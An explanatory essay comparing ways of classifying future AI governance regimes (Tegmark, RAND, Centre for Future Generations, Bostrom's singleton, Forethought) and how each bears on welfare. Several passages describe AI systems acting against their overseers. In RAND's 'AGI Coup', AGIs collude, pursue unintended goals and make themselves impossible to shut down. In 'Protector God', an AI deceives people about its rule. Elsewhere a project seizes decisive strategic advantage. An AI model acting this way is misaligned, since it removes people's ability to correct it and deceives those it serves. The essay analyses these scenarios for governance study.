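# Types of future AI governance regime and what each would mean for welfare

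## What a governance regime is and how its welfare can be judged

An AI governance regime is a lasting arrangement that settles who decides what powerful AI systems do, and by what procedure. It could be a world body with a monopoly on advanced AI, a standoff between two armed states, a company board that answers to shareholders, or an AI system that people have given the final say. Who decides matters because AI systems may come to do much of the work, the science and perhaps the fighting that people do now. Whoever directs them would then have more influence over how lives go than past governments had. Judging a regime by its welfare means asking how well life goes under it for all beings with interests, including animals and any minds that run on computers.

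### Regimes and single rules

Political scientists used the word "regime" for relations between states long before they studied AI governance. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in some area of international affairs. Principles are beliefs about what is true and right, norms set out rights and obligations, rules require or forbid specific acts, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint decisions. For Krasner, the principles and norms define the regime, so states can rewrite its rules and procedures many times without creating a new one.

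A regime can survive violations and changes to its rules as long as its basic norms hold. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken the regime that protects foreign envoys, but they do so secretly and leave the norm intact. The groups that seized American diplomats with the Iranian government's approval attacked the regime itself. In AI governance, a law that obliges companies to test their models before release adds a rule, and a new licensing agency changes a procedure, but both leave governments with final authority over companies. If a government gave that authority to an AI system, or if a company grew strong enough to ignore the law, the regime would have changed, even if every statute remained in force.

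Krasner uses "regime" more narrowly than is common in debates about AI. His regimes link sovereign states and carry some sense of obligation, so they exclude the restraint that armies showed in the Korean War, which rested on short-term calculation. In the AI debate, a dictator who rules by force alone also has a regime, provided the rule lasts. The term also implies little about quality or size. *Advanced AI governance*, a review of the literature, covers norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions at every level, most of which could help form a regime but are not regimes themselves.

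Susan Strange, whom Krasner quotes, objected that talk of regimes hides the power and interests that drive states, and that regimes collapse once bargaining power shifts. Her objection is stronger for AI, where a new model can shift bargaining power within months. Krasner also reports a middle position, that regimes matter when parties who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they coordinated, but not when each party cares only about its lead over the others. Much of the disagreement about rival AI powers is about which of these two situations they would be in.

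### Terms for the technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Some definitions are stricter or looser. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Forecasts depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

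Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Governance problems arise well before AI reaches that level, but several arguments about one actor taking over the world depend on superintelligence.

Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what some person or group wants it to pursue. That person or group has to be named, because a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as a tendency to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or a whole society.

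An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on until people were far behind. Part of this loop already exists. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself".

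A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the size of the lead needed depends on the rivals. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Taking control of the world may also be harder than destroying it, because a would-be ruler has to survive the counterattack.

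Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes extremely hard to reverse. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives three possible examples: a permanent world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. People disagree about whether anyone could make such things permanent.

### Three questions

Regimes differ in who decides, what goals the AI systems pursue, and how many powerful agents there are.

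The decider is whoever has the final say when the parties involved disagree. It may be one ruler, a few people (a ruling party, say, or the heads of some companies), an elected body, shareholders who vote in proportion to their stakes, or AI systems. Many others have influence, and *Advanced AI governance* lists companies, states, chip suppliers, universities, standards bodies, international organisations, the media and the public.

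People with formal authority may also lack actual control. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for a world in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system seizing it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer a way to look for this. They grade AI agents by how far each can act without outside direction, starting from systems that do only what their principal (whoever directs them) dictates. They add that the principal is usually a person or group but may be another AI system. AI systems could direct one another in a long chain that ends with an official who approves whatever they submit.

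As for goals, the systems might follow whatever orders their operator gives, or a fixed code that binds the operator too. They might pursue extrapolated human values, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, though nobody yet knows how to write these down. Or they might pursue goals nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen: developers may train a system on an objective that only approximates what they meant, or the system may learn a goal that fits its training data and then wrongly apply it in new situations. Mixtures are possible, and some researchers work on "pluralistic alignment", which tries to balance the conflicting preferences of different groups inside one system.

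An agent, human or AI, counts as powerful if it is strong enough that no other agent can rule it. A billion running AI programs that all answer to one authority count as one agent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world with several powerful agents is multipolar. The number of powerful agents does not determine who makes the decisions, since Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine.

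Some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, if AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and are strong enough to resist correction, they also make the decisions, even if the constitution gives that power to someone else.

### The world of December 2026

Several rival companies lead AI development, and none has kept a long lead over all the others. Sarma and colleagues count four major releases in 25 days at the end of 2025, from xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which briefly took top places on capability tests. The following February, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. There is more than one powerful agent, but how many depends on whether we count companies or states. Companies have no armies, and a government can compel a company on its own territory. If we count by military force, the powerful agents are therefore a handful of states,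 led by the United States and China.

AI models get their goals partly from documents that describe how they should behave. Companies write these documents, train their models to follow them, and let users give instructions within those limits. The companies can also revise the documents. Because training is imperfect, models also end up with some unintended goals.

People still hold formal authority, with executives and boards in charge of the companies and legislators, officials and courts above them. It is harder to establish how much of this authority they exercise, because AI systems do a growing share of the work they base their decisions on.

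By Krasner's test this is barely a regime, because expectations have not converged on who would have final authority if one company or one state reached superintelligence first. The parties might well give quite different answers.

### Measures of welfare

One way to judge welfare starts by giving each life a number for how well it goes, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. This assumes a lot, because there is no agreed way to put a contented farmer and a frightened hen on one scale. Even with such numbers, there are several ways to combine them into a judgment of overall welfare.

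The total view adds up the welfare of all beings, and the average view divides that sum by the number of beings. A third approach focuses on the worst off, and in its purest form ranks outcomes only by the lowest individual welfare. Suffering-focused views give priority to lives or experiences with welfare below zero, and the strictest ignore everything above zero. Three invented worlds show how much the rankings from these views can differ.

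| | Rich and uneven | Small and equal | Vast and modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 10 billion at 90, 1 billion at −20 | 5 billion at 60 | 200 billion at 6 |
| Total (billions) | 880 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Average | 80 | 60 | 6 |
| Worst off | −20 | 60 | 6 |
| Sum of lives below zero (billions) | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The vast world has the highest total welfare, the rich world has the highest average, and the small world is best for its worst-off members. On the strictest suffering-focused view, the small and vast worlds rank equally.

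Each measure has a consequence that most people find hard to accept. On the total view, enough lives barely worth living outweigh any smaller population of excellent ones, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The average view avoids this, but it implies that adding a person with a good life at 50 makes the rich world worse by lowering its average, even if that person harms nobody. If only the lowest number matters, it makes no difference whether one person is at −20 or a billion are. If only suffering matters, an empty planet is as good as either of the two worlds without suffering. Milder suffering-focused views give bad lives extra weight, so their verdicts depend on how much. In the rich world, the billion bad lives would have to count 45 times as heavily as the good ones to cancel them out.

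Another variant still adds up everyone's welfare but caps the value of the total. Forethought writes it as V = f(Σvᵢ), where vᵢ is the welfare of individual i and f is a curve that always rises but flattens towards an upper limit, such as tanh. The cap can reverse a choice between regimes. In an example from the same essay, advanced bioweapons create a 1 percent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but lost diversity and authoritarian control would make the future permanently 5 percent less valuable.

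Forethought splits the effect of any action into two parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if the world avoids it. The subscript x marks the action and b the baseline. Suppose a world government would raise P from 0.99 to 1 but lower K from 100 to 95. The change in safety then contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the change in quality contributes 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The expected value of the future is therefore 4 points lower with a world government.

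If the 5 percent loss instead falls on total welfare, and value follows the flattening curve, the world government is the better choice. When total welfare stands at 3 on the curve's scale, where tanh is nearly flat, a drop to 2.85 lowers value only from 0.995 to 0.993. A certain 0.993 is better than a 99 percent chance of 0.995. The risk and the loss of welfare are the same as before, but extra welfare now adds little value to a future that is already very good.

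### Whose welfare counts

A measure of welfare must also specify whose welfare counts. The narrowest group in common use is the people now alive. If only they count, nearly all that matters is how a regime performs over the next several decades, because later benefits will do little for people who have died by then. If future people count too, how long the regime lasts and what it turns into matter more, because there could be vastly more future people than present ones.

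Counting or excluding animals can change how worlds rank, even if the measure and the worlds stay the same. Suppose the billion lives at −20 in the rich and uneven world are animals on farms. If they are left out, that world has no suffering, an average of 90 and nobody below 90, so it now beats the small and equal one on the state of the worst off. Forethought's sketch of a utopia that would satisfy common sense includes minimal suffering among both nonhuman animals and non-biological beings, so at least these writers don't find it strange to count them.

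Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers and might have welfare of their own, are the most uncertain entry, because there is no settled view on whether any exist or could. If they can exist, policy would determine their number far more directly than it has ever determined the number of humans, because whoever controls the hardware could copy a mind as many times as the hardware allowed. On a total view that includes digital minds, the decision about how many to run, and in what condition, might outweigh everything else a regime does, but on a view that counts only people now alive, it would matter only for its effects on them.

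## The classifications proposed so far

People were listing possible AI futures well before current systems existed, but hardly any set out to classify governance regimes. Some lists sort futures by how people and superintelligent machines end up living together. Others sort them by which country gains power, by what officials would have to decide in the next few years, or by what people hope for. All of them touch on who decides, what goals the AI systems pursue and how many powerful agents there are, but none covers all three well, and most include little about how well anyone would live.

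### How the authors built their lists

The best-known list is the twelve outcomes in *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017), which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses to a line or two each. In three, nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), people return to life without modern technology ("Reversion"), or they wipe themselves out first ("Self-destruction"). In four, one superintelligence has final authority over living humans. It enforces strict rules that most people welcome ("Benevolent Dictator"), does as little as it can beyond preventing a second superintelligence ("Gatekeeper"), helps in secret so that people still feel in charge ("Protector God"), or keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals ("Zookeeper").

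In two more scenarios, machines replace humanity. They exterminate people in "Conquerors", while in "Descendants" they give people a graceful exit and people come to see them as worthy heirs. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligence and use what it produces for good or bad ends. In the last two, humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds copied into computers) live together peacefully. "Libertarian Utopia" also includes superintelligences, and property rights keep the peace. "Egalitarian Utopia" abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income.

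The list has no axes, so this grouping is only one way to arrange the twelve scenarios, and it is hard to tell what is missing. For example, none of them resembles a world in which two rival states, each with its own superintelligence, hold each other in check for a century. Tegmark does discuss worlds with several centres of power elsewhere in the book. He ends that discussion with a series of branching questions about whether people will ever build human-level AGI, whether AI will then improve quickly, slowly or not at all, and who or what will control the intelligence explosion and its aftermath, and with what goals. The last of these combines the question of who decides with the question of goals.

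Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), who work at RAND, an American policy research institute, wrote *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* for American officials. Their classification starts from two axes: how centralised AGI development is and who gains power from it.

| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
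| Several developers in a tight race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The RAND team reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and revised them. They borrowed from assumption-based planning, a method in which analysts write down a plan's assumptions and watch for signs that they are failing. They chose scenarios for the size of their impact rather than their likelihood, and they warn that the scenarios may lean towards technical factors because most interviewees were AI experts.

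The draft shown to the interviewees looked quite different from the final table. It sorted futures by whether governance "wins" or "loses". Governance wins if people keep AGI under control or decide not to build it. It loses if AGI takes over, if one country or alliance keeps AGI for itself, or if armed groups and other non-state actors use it to break up the existing order. The draft is closer to a classification of regimes than the published table, which replaced successful governance with national advantage. The interviewers also asked which future was most likely and which was most preferable. The published summary gives themes from the answers but no counts, so the 26 interviews can't serve as a poll.

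A more mechanical procedure lies behind the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios that this European think tank finished in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters that could change a major policy choice, then removed those that were mainly causes or mainly effects of others. Nine remained:

- AI agents that reliably do ordinary office tasks
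- AI that can make AI research at least three times faster
- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse
- an alignment method that still works when humans can no longer judge the output
- an American lead of less than a year over China
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others
- a very large model with openly available weights (the trained numbers that make up a model)
- a state-funded race between the United States and China
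- a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries

Nine yes-or-no answers give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre checked pairs and triplets of answers and excluded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded a state race without automated AI research, which removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Another excluded a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead and no treaty, which removes 64, 16 of which the first rule had already removed. Together the two rules remove 176 combinations, about a third of the total. The first rule is open to doubt. The Centre reasoned that AI was unlikely to become a top security priority without the runaway gains that automated research might bring, but the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, which cannot improve themselves.

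The surviving combinations fell into about ten storylines, which the Centre reduced to five scenarios after comments from 20 experts without direct ties to industry: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers argued that a long standoff was also plausible, so the published scenario has both endings. The Centre gave no probabilities. The scenarios depend a good deal on the judgement of the people who discarded combinations, as the Centre more or less acknowledges, even though the method looks mechanical.

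*AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a 2025 workshop run by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, is more a warning than a classification. Its main finding is that governments should prepare for the full range of AI development, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The risks it lists, such as attacks by rogue actors and the decline of nations that adopt AI slowly, threaten states under almost any regime.

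### Simpler maps and hopeful visions

Some schemes in online discussion use far fewer variables. One map has two scales, the number of sovereign actors and the share of governing that AI does. Its corners are a world of competing nation states run by people, a "panoptic state" in which one human elite watches everybody, an "artificial agora" of countless AI systems with different owners and goals, and a single AI that governs the world. The map leaves out alignment by assuming that AI systems obey, so that it can be used to examine whether obedient AI could still lead to disaster. As a result, it puts a benign AI ruler and a monstrous one in the same corner.

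Another scheme counts only AI systems. There may be one (Bostrom's singleton), a handful (an oligopoly), or an enormous population in which no single system matters much. The distinction is useful because "multipolar" covers both of the last two, and they behave differently, although the boundary between them is blurry. Each of four strong AI systems has to anticipate what the other three will do, as in a game of strategy. In a population of four billion, the outcome depends on which systems make the most copies of themselves, so the economics of large markets and the theory of evolution are better guides.

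*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, covers only futures that somebody wants. It sorts them into five clusters:

- abundance and cheap negotiation make cooperation pay better than conflict
- many communities live by their own values, and everyone has a secured right to leave
- people put off permanent choices until they understand more
- humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in a deal with its AI successors
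- AI works out what people would want on reflection and acts on it

According to the essay, people can combine the clusters, which sit at different levels of abstraction. Abundance is a claim about why cooperation might arise, and exit rights are a claim about what norms should govern it, so a single world could easily have both. The clusters therefore can't be used to assign each future to exactly one category.

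### What each classification covers

| Classification | Who decides | Goals of the AI systems | Number of powerful agents | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve outcomes (Tegmark) | In most outcomes | Mostly implied by a label such as "benevolent" | Implied, often one | How people feel about their situation, in a phrase |
| Eight scenarios (Pavel and colleagues) | Which country or developer leads | Central only to The AGI Coup | Yes, as developers | A side variable |
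| Five scenarios (Centre for Future Generations) | Partly, through state projects and treaties | One yes-or-no answer on alignment | Indirectly, through leads and open weights | None of the nine parameters |
| Map with two scales | Humans or AI, by degree | Left out on purpose | Yes, as sovereign actors | No |
| Singleton, oligopoly, large population | Not asked | Not asked | Yes, as AI systems | No |
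| Five clusters of positive visions (*Mapping Positive Visions*) | In some clusters | In some clusters | Assumed in some clusters | Flourishing, without a measure |

Welfare is the part these classifications cover least well. Pavel and colleagues list citizens' well-being among the related variables they consider where it seems important. Their Authoritarian Advantage scenario, for instance, includes unemployment and unrest in America and nearly perfect repression of dissidents elsewhere. But their outcome axis measures national power relative to the position before AGI. Cold War 2, in which the United States has rough parity with China, is therefore in the column where America's adversaries gain, since America has lost its clear edge.

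They also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, but merged it into the first two columns because such gains usually favour one side. This is a serious omission on any measure that counts people equally, because more than three quarters of humanity lives outside the United States and China, and this outcome could matter most to them.

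The Centre for Future Generations' procedure also excluded welfare, but in a different way. Its initial parameters included job losses of at least five percentage points in the United States, and a majority or near-majority of Americans coming to see AI systems as conscious. The Centre dropped job losses because they are an effect of how autonomous AI becomes, and perceived consciousness because it is a cause that works mainly through treaties. Both decisions make sense if the aim is to avoid overlapping parameters. They are unhelpful for judging regimes by welfare, because welfare is an effect of other things and a procedure that filters out effects will always remove it.

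*Mapping Positive Visions* places the positive vision most concerned with suffering outside its five clusters, because it concerns biology more than political structure. In this vision, the philosopher David Pearce proposes re-engineering biology to remove the basis of pain and depression, so that future minds would move between degrees of bliss. In principle, almost any regime could carry out or forbid such a programme. The essay does raise the question of whose preferences an AI should extrapolate, and notes that the future would look very different if the answer included animals or digital minds.

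### What counts as one agent

The classifications differ in what they count as a powerful agent, and the choice can change the total a lot. Suppose three American companies and two Chinese ones each have AGI and each run a hundred million copies, and each government can force its companies to obey. Counting developers gives five powerful agents, counting states gives two, and counting running AI systems gives 500 million.

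An agent counts as powerful only if no other agent can rule it, so the count is two. It would rise to five if the companies grew strong enough to defy their governments. The count therefore depends on who could overrule whom, which is much harder to observe than the number of companies or data centres. This may not become clear until a government gives an order that a company badly wants to refuse.

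Nested organisations complicate this further. Tegmark points out that cells cooperate in bodies, people in companies and nations, and nations in organisations such as the European Union, with each level giving up some power to the one above. A world can have one authority for trade and twenty for war. For AI regimes, the sensible level to use is the highest one at which somebody can enforce a decision about powerful AI systems, even if other matters are settled at other levels.

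Copies of one AI might not act together, even though they are identical programs. Tegmark imagines a superintelligence called Prometheus that takes great care to keep its modules around the world from diverging. Distance makes this harder. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back, about as long as one step of human thought. An AI that performs one step every billionth of a second would get through a hundred million steps while waiting for a reply. If each step corresponds to a tenth of a second of human thinking, the wait would feel like about four months.

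The argument is weaker for systems like today's. Language models produce at most a few thousand word fragments a second, so during the same delay they would produce only a few hundred, about a paragraph or two. An organisation of such systems could coordinate across the planet far more closely than any human empire did. Whether they would want to depends on their goals, so the number of agents can't be settled without some idea of what those goals are.

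### Whether the questions are independent

The previous section's five kinds of decider and four kinds of goal, with either one powerful agent or several, give 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 combinations. Some of them don't make sense when examined.

AI systems can't have the final say and follow whatever an operator orders, because the operator would then have the final say. This removes two combinations. Another eight pair human deciders with AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and these last only while the systems are too weak to resist correction. A fixed code also causes problems. If a company's AI refuses any order that breaks a code nobody can amend, the board decides only what the code leaves open. The people who wrote the code, who may have died long ago, have the final say on everything else.

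These cases suggest a sharper way to ask who decides, which is to ask whether an AI system's goals or a person's order prevails when the two conflict. When they agree, it can be impossible to tell from outside who is in charge.

The questions are also causally linked. In Cold War 2, Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI stays expensive, so only large firms and states can build it. In The Wild Frontier, they assume that it is cheap, and a great many actors get it. The offence-defence balance (whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage when both are equally equipped) also matters. In The New '90s, AI favours attackers, so the American government takes direct control of development and keeps the technology from spreading. In the scenario led by a coalition of democracies, AI favours neither side, and AGI spreads among allies. Two technical facts, the cost of AGI and the offence-defence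 balance, therefore partly determine how many powerful agents there are and who directs them. Pavel and colleagues concede that their axes are "not fully independent", since political choices before AGI also affect how concentrated development becomes.

Speed is another common cause. A fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within days, lets the leader take over before anyone can copy the technology. Tegmark credits Bostrom and others with this point, and notes that if progress takes decades, competitors catch up and drive the leader's profits down.

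The questions are still useful even though their answers are related, just as doctors record both height and weight. But multiplying the probabilities as though they were independent can give the wrong result. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a single powerful agent and a 20 percent chance that AI systems end up deciding. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 10 percent. If the same fast takeoff tends to produce both, it could be as high as 20 percent.

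The order of the questions also matters. In a world with several powerful agents, each has its own decider and its own AI systems. In Cold War 2, for example, an elected government may direct American AI while a ruling party directs China's, and nobody decides for the world. So one has to identify the agents before asking who directs each one and what its AI systems pursue.

### Transition or end state

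A governance regime lasts, by definition, but many of the published scenarios describe a transition between arrangements. The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios are meant to help officials with choices they will soon face, so they run year by year into the early 2030s and stop at about the point where a lasting regime would begin. Most of the visions collected in *Mapping Positive Visions* instead describe a stable end state and skip the dangerous years before it, when AI is advancing quickly, the institutions for cooperation are unfinished and it is unsettled who will hold power.

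The essay separates visions that name a destination from those that name a "generator", meaning conditions or processes that should lead somewhere good without fixing where. A bargain that gives humanity a limited share of the universe is a destination, while a world of many communities with a right to leave is a generator, since its inhabitants could build almost anything. A classification that lists both as end states will compare an outcome with conditions that could lead to many different outcomes.

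Arrangements meant to be temporary are the hardest to classify. In what the essay calls waypoint futures, people avoid irreversible choices until they have reflected for long enough, and somebody has to judge when that is. Making the world safe enough for reflection may also require permanent decisions about world government, space settlement and the use of AI, which are the decisions people wanted to reflect on. The institutions that protect the period of reflection could then become the permanent regime.

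The map with two scales is based on the premise that competition and automation push the world towards a single governing AI unless civilisation collapses first, so most of its corners are transitional. The panoptic state could still last long enough to count as a regime, because surveillance helps it suppress opposition. The agora would be unstable, so it probably couldn't count as one.

It also helps to record who could end the arrangement in each scenario, and how. A regime that voters can replace is different from one with the same structure that nobody can replace, even if the two look identical for the first ten years. The difference matters for welfare because the second may last much longer. If eight billion people live equally badly under both, and the first lasts ten years and the second a thousand, the second does a hundred times as much harm on the total view.

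### Three scenarios coded by hand

Applying the three questions to scenarios by different authors shows how well they work in practice.

| Scenario | Who decides | Goals | Powerful agents | Where the coding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AGI Coup (Pavel and colleagues) | AI systems, on much of global policy | Unintended | One coalition, if it holds | The count depends on collusion |
| Benevolent Dictator (Conn) | One AI, with some local choice for people | Probably extrapolated human values | One | There are deciders at two levels |
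| Artificial agora (map with two scales) | Owners or AI systems | As varied as the agents | A great many | One label covers several regimes |

In The AGI Coup, a few companies race to build AGI, and armed forces come to rely on it for critical tasks. AI systems then speed up AI research until they are clearly superhuman. Rushed development leaves the safeguards too weak, and the systems begin to coordinate, pursue their own goals and make themselves so essential that people can't turn them off. A coalition of AGIs becomes the dominant power in the world.

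The goals in this scenario are easy to code, but the number of agents isn't. Pavel and colleagues put the scenario in the row where one actor leads development, but they describe several companies and several AGIs. Coding it as one agent is right if the AGIs collude as reliably as the scenario assumes, though no research had shown collusion on that scale when the team wrote. If the AGIs stopped cooperating, the world would have several powerful agents and perhaps a war between them. The team also mentions that people might hand over authority voluntarily because AGI administers things more efficiently. AI systems might end up deciding in that case too, but their goals needn't be unintended. The heading therefore covers two codings, which would have very different consequences for welfare.

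In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, one AI runs society, everybody knows it, and most people approve. In a fuller version, the AI studies human behaviour, brains and genes to work out what a good life is, then divides the Earth into sectors. Weapons, violence, evasion of surveillance and rival superintelligences are illegal everywhere. Within those limits, each sector makes its own laws, so a religious person can live in a strictly religious sector.

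This world can be described as rule by a single AI or as a set of self-governing sectors under a few shared rules. The second description closely resembles the liberal futures in *Mapping Positive Visions*, where people can leave any community but not the framework that protects their right to leave. The questions lead to the first description because the AI prevails in any conflict, though someone who cares mostly about daily life might well prefer the second. The objections to this world also concern the AI's rule. Some people resent the surveillance, want more children than the rules allow, or mind that humanity no longer shapes its own future.

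The artificial agora fits the coding least well. It covers at least four arrangements. Near its lower edge, AI systems are powerful tools and their owners decide, while near its upper edge the AI systems make the final decisions and people have almost no influence. Towards the centre of the map, a few blocs hold most of the AI. At the far left, power is so fragmented that nobody can list the agents. The assumption that AI systems obey also fits poorly with the upper edge, where they pursue their own goals. If the agora is as unstable as the map's logic implies, it may not be a regime at all.

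### Differences the three questions miss

Some futures with the same code would still be very different to live in. In both the Protector God and the Benevolent Dictator, one AI has the final say and roughly humane goals, but people know the dictator exists, while many doubt that the protector does. If welfare consists only of how life feels, the protector's secrecy may do no harm and may even help, since people would feel in charge of their own destiny. If welfare includes really being in charge, or not being deceived about something so important, people under the protector would be worse off than they could know.

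In both The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage, one state is far ahead and AI serves it. For the people living there, the two differ in whether courts and elections still restrain the government and in what the leading state does with its surplus. The entry for who decides records part of this difference if the coder writes "elected body" or "ruling party" instead of a country's name, but the RAND table doesn't do this.

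Classifying regimes by the number of agents or by who decides doesn't capture how resources are distributed. Libertarian Utopia and Egalitarian Utopia both have many kinds of minds living in peace, and they differ most sharply in who owns things. Under property rights alone, a landowner might live very comfortably by leasing land to machines, while someone with nothing to sell could starve. Digital minds that can copy themselves might divide an inheritance among so many copies that each has barely enough to keep running. On the total view, the result could still rank high, provided those lives are worth living, while on the average view it could rank far below the egalitarian world. Anyone who wants to compare regimes by welfare therefore also has to ask how each would divide what the machines produce.

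## One authority for the whole world

The simplest regime to describe is a single powerful agent with authority over everyone else. Supporters want it to be strong enough to stop rivals from together ruining the world, but critics fear that nobody could then stop the authority itself.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power. Even a true world government wouldn't qualify if independent colonies in space were within reach of Earth.

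A singleton doesn't have to be a government. Bostrom's examples include a world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a human mind that has been uploaded to a computer and become powerful enough to dominate the world. Two others have no ruler. In one, every advanced culture comes to share the same basic values, and this agreement takes the place of a government. In the other, a moral code spreads because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders.

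Such a code could enforce itself. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent loses 2 units by obeying it and would gain 10 from good treatment by everyone else. If a share x of agents follow the code, joining brings 10x units, which exceeds the loss once x is above one fifth. Each new follower then makes joining more attractive to the rest. Below one fifth, the code dies out unless its early followers accept a loss. Bostrom adds that people must be able to monitor compliance, and that the code counts as a singleton only if it is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of a whole world society.

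A singleton could also leave people a lot of freedom, as a liberal state does. Bostrom thinks some singletons would be rigid, unimaginative and eager to expand their powers, like a bad bureaucracy, but that it is a mistake to assume they all would be.

What all singletons share is the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties who each follow their own interest leave everyone worse off. Bostrom lists four:

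- Arms races cost a great deal even if no war follows, and new weapons could make a war fatal to humanity.
- A race to colonise space could burn up resources that later generations would need, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts.
- One state, group or person could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to take enormous resources or harm everyone else.
- Evolution could favour beings that spend everything on copying themselves over beings whose lives are worth living. A singleton could change which traits pay, for example by taxing copies.

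The third problem is an odd one to list, because the group that wins such a lead may itself become a singleton. Bostrom answers that a singleton founded beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This argument supports forming one early and by agreement, but it has little force once one group is already far ahead.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. But the trend has been uneven. The United Nations had 51 members at its founding and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a central authority, while cryptography would help people hide from it.

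### How the first AGI project could end up governing

Most proposals for world government begin with a treaty. The scenario in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) needs no such plan, because a research project becomes a government by succeeding. The argument has four steps:

1. Developers manage to align AGI, so somebody has to choose what to align it to. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say over the document that guides the AGI, including unclear cases and amendments. The board then controls that AGI and whatever systems the project builds next.
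2. A large intelligence explosion follows, and the project soon has superintelligence.
3. Unless other actors intervene quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop rivals from developing superintelligence through sabotage, persuasion or force.
4. At some point, therefore, the project determines what happens next for the world. It could publish its models or hand them to elected leaders, but only if it chose to.

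Most of the doubt is about the second and third steps, which require progress that is fast, lasts long enough, and needs little help from outside the project. Forethought calls its list of feats speculative and says only that current evidence can't rule out such an explosion. People also disagree about how likely one project is to pull that far ahead.

The first step also has a gap. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's note argued that an AI able to refuse any order that would overthrow human rule is itself the ruler. The objection is fair if the AI has a code that the board can't amend. It is weaker if the board can amend everything, but then only its own rules restrain the board.

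The route also depends on who builds AGI first. Forethought considers a private company least likely to become a world government, because its own government has far more force, can monitor it and can seize it. A single state has no government above it, although other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until it shared the model. A consortium of states would have more combined force and could include the whole chip supply chain, so outsiders would have little to threaten it with. Adding member states protects the project from capture by any one of them, but it also removes outsiders who could have checked the project as a whole.

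### Six design features

Forethought uses this scenario to derive six features it would want in the first AGI project. It holds these views weakly, and claims only that the prospect of world government makes the features more desirable.

The first is that a government should lead the project. Company boards were neither designed nor tested for governing political power. An AGI aligned to a chief executive would make that person close to an autocrat. If it were aligned to the board's rules instead, the chief executive might still outwit, collude with or ignore the board. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would run the world. Governments have more legitimacy, and democracy is the best method tried so far for controlling political power. Forethought also expects that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, hastily and without involving other countries.

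These reasons are in some tension. Shareholders could rule the world only if the company escaped its own government's control, which Forethought thinks is the least likely outcome. The argument therefore rests mainly on the point about haste. Forethought concedes in a footnote that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do and might be worse at preventing a takeover by misaligned AI.

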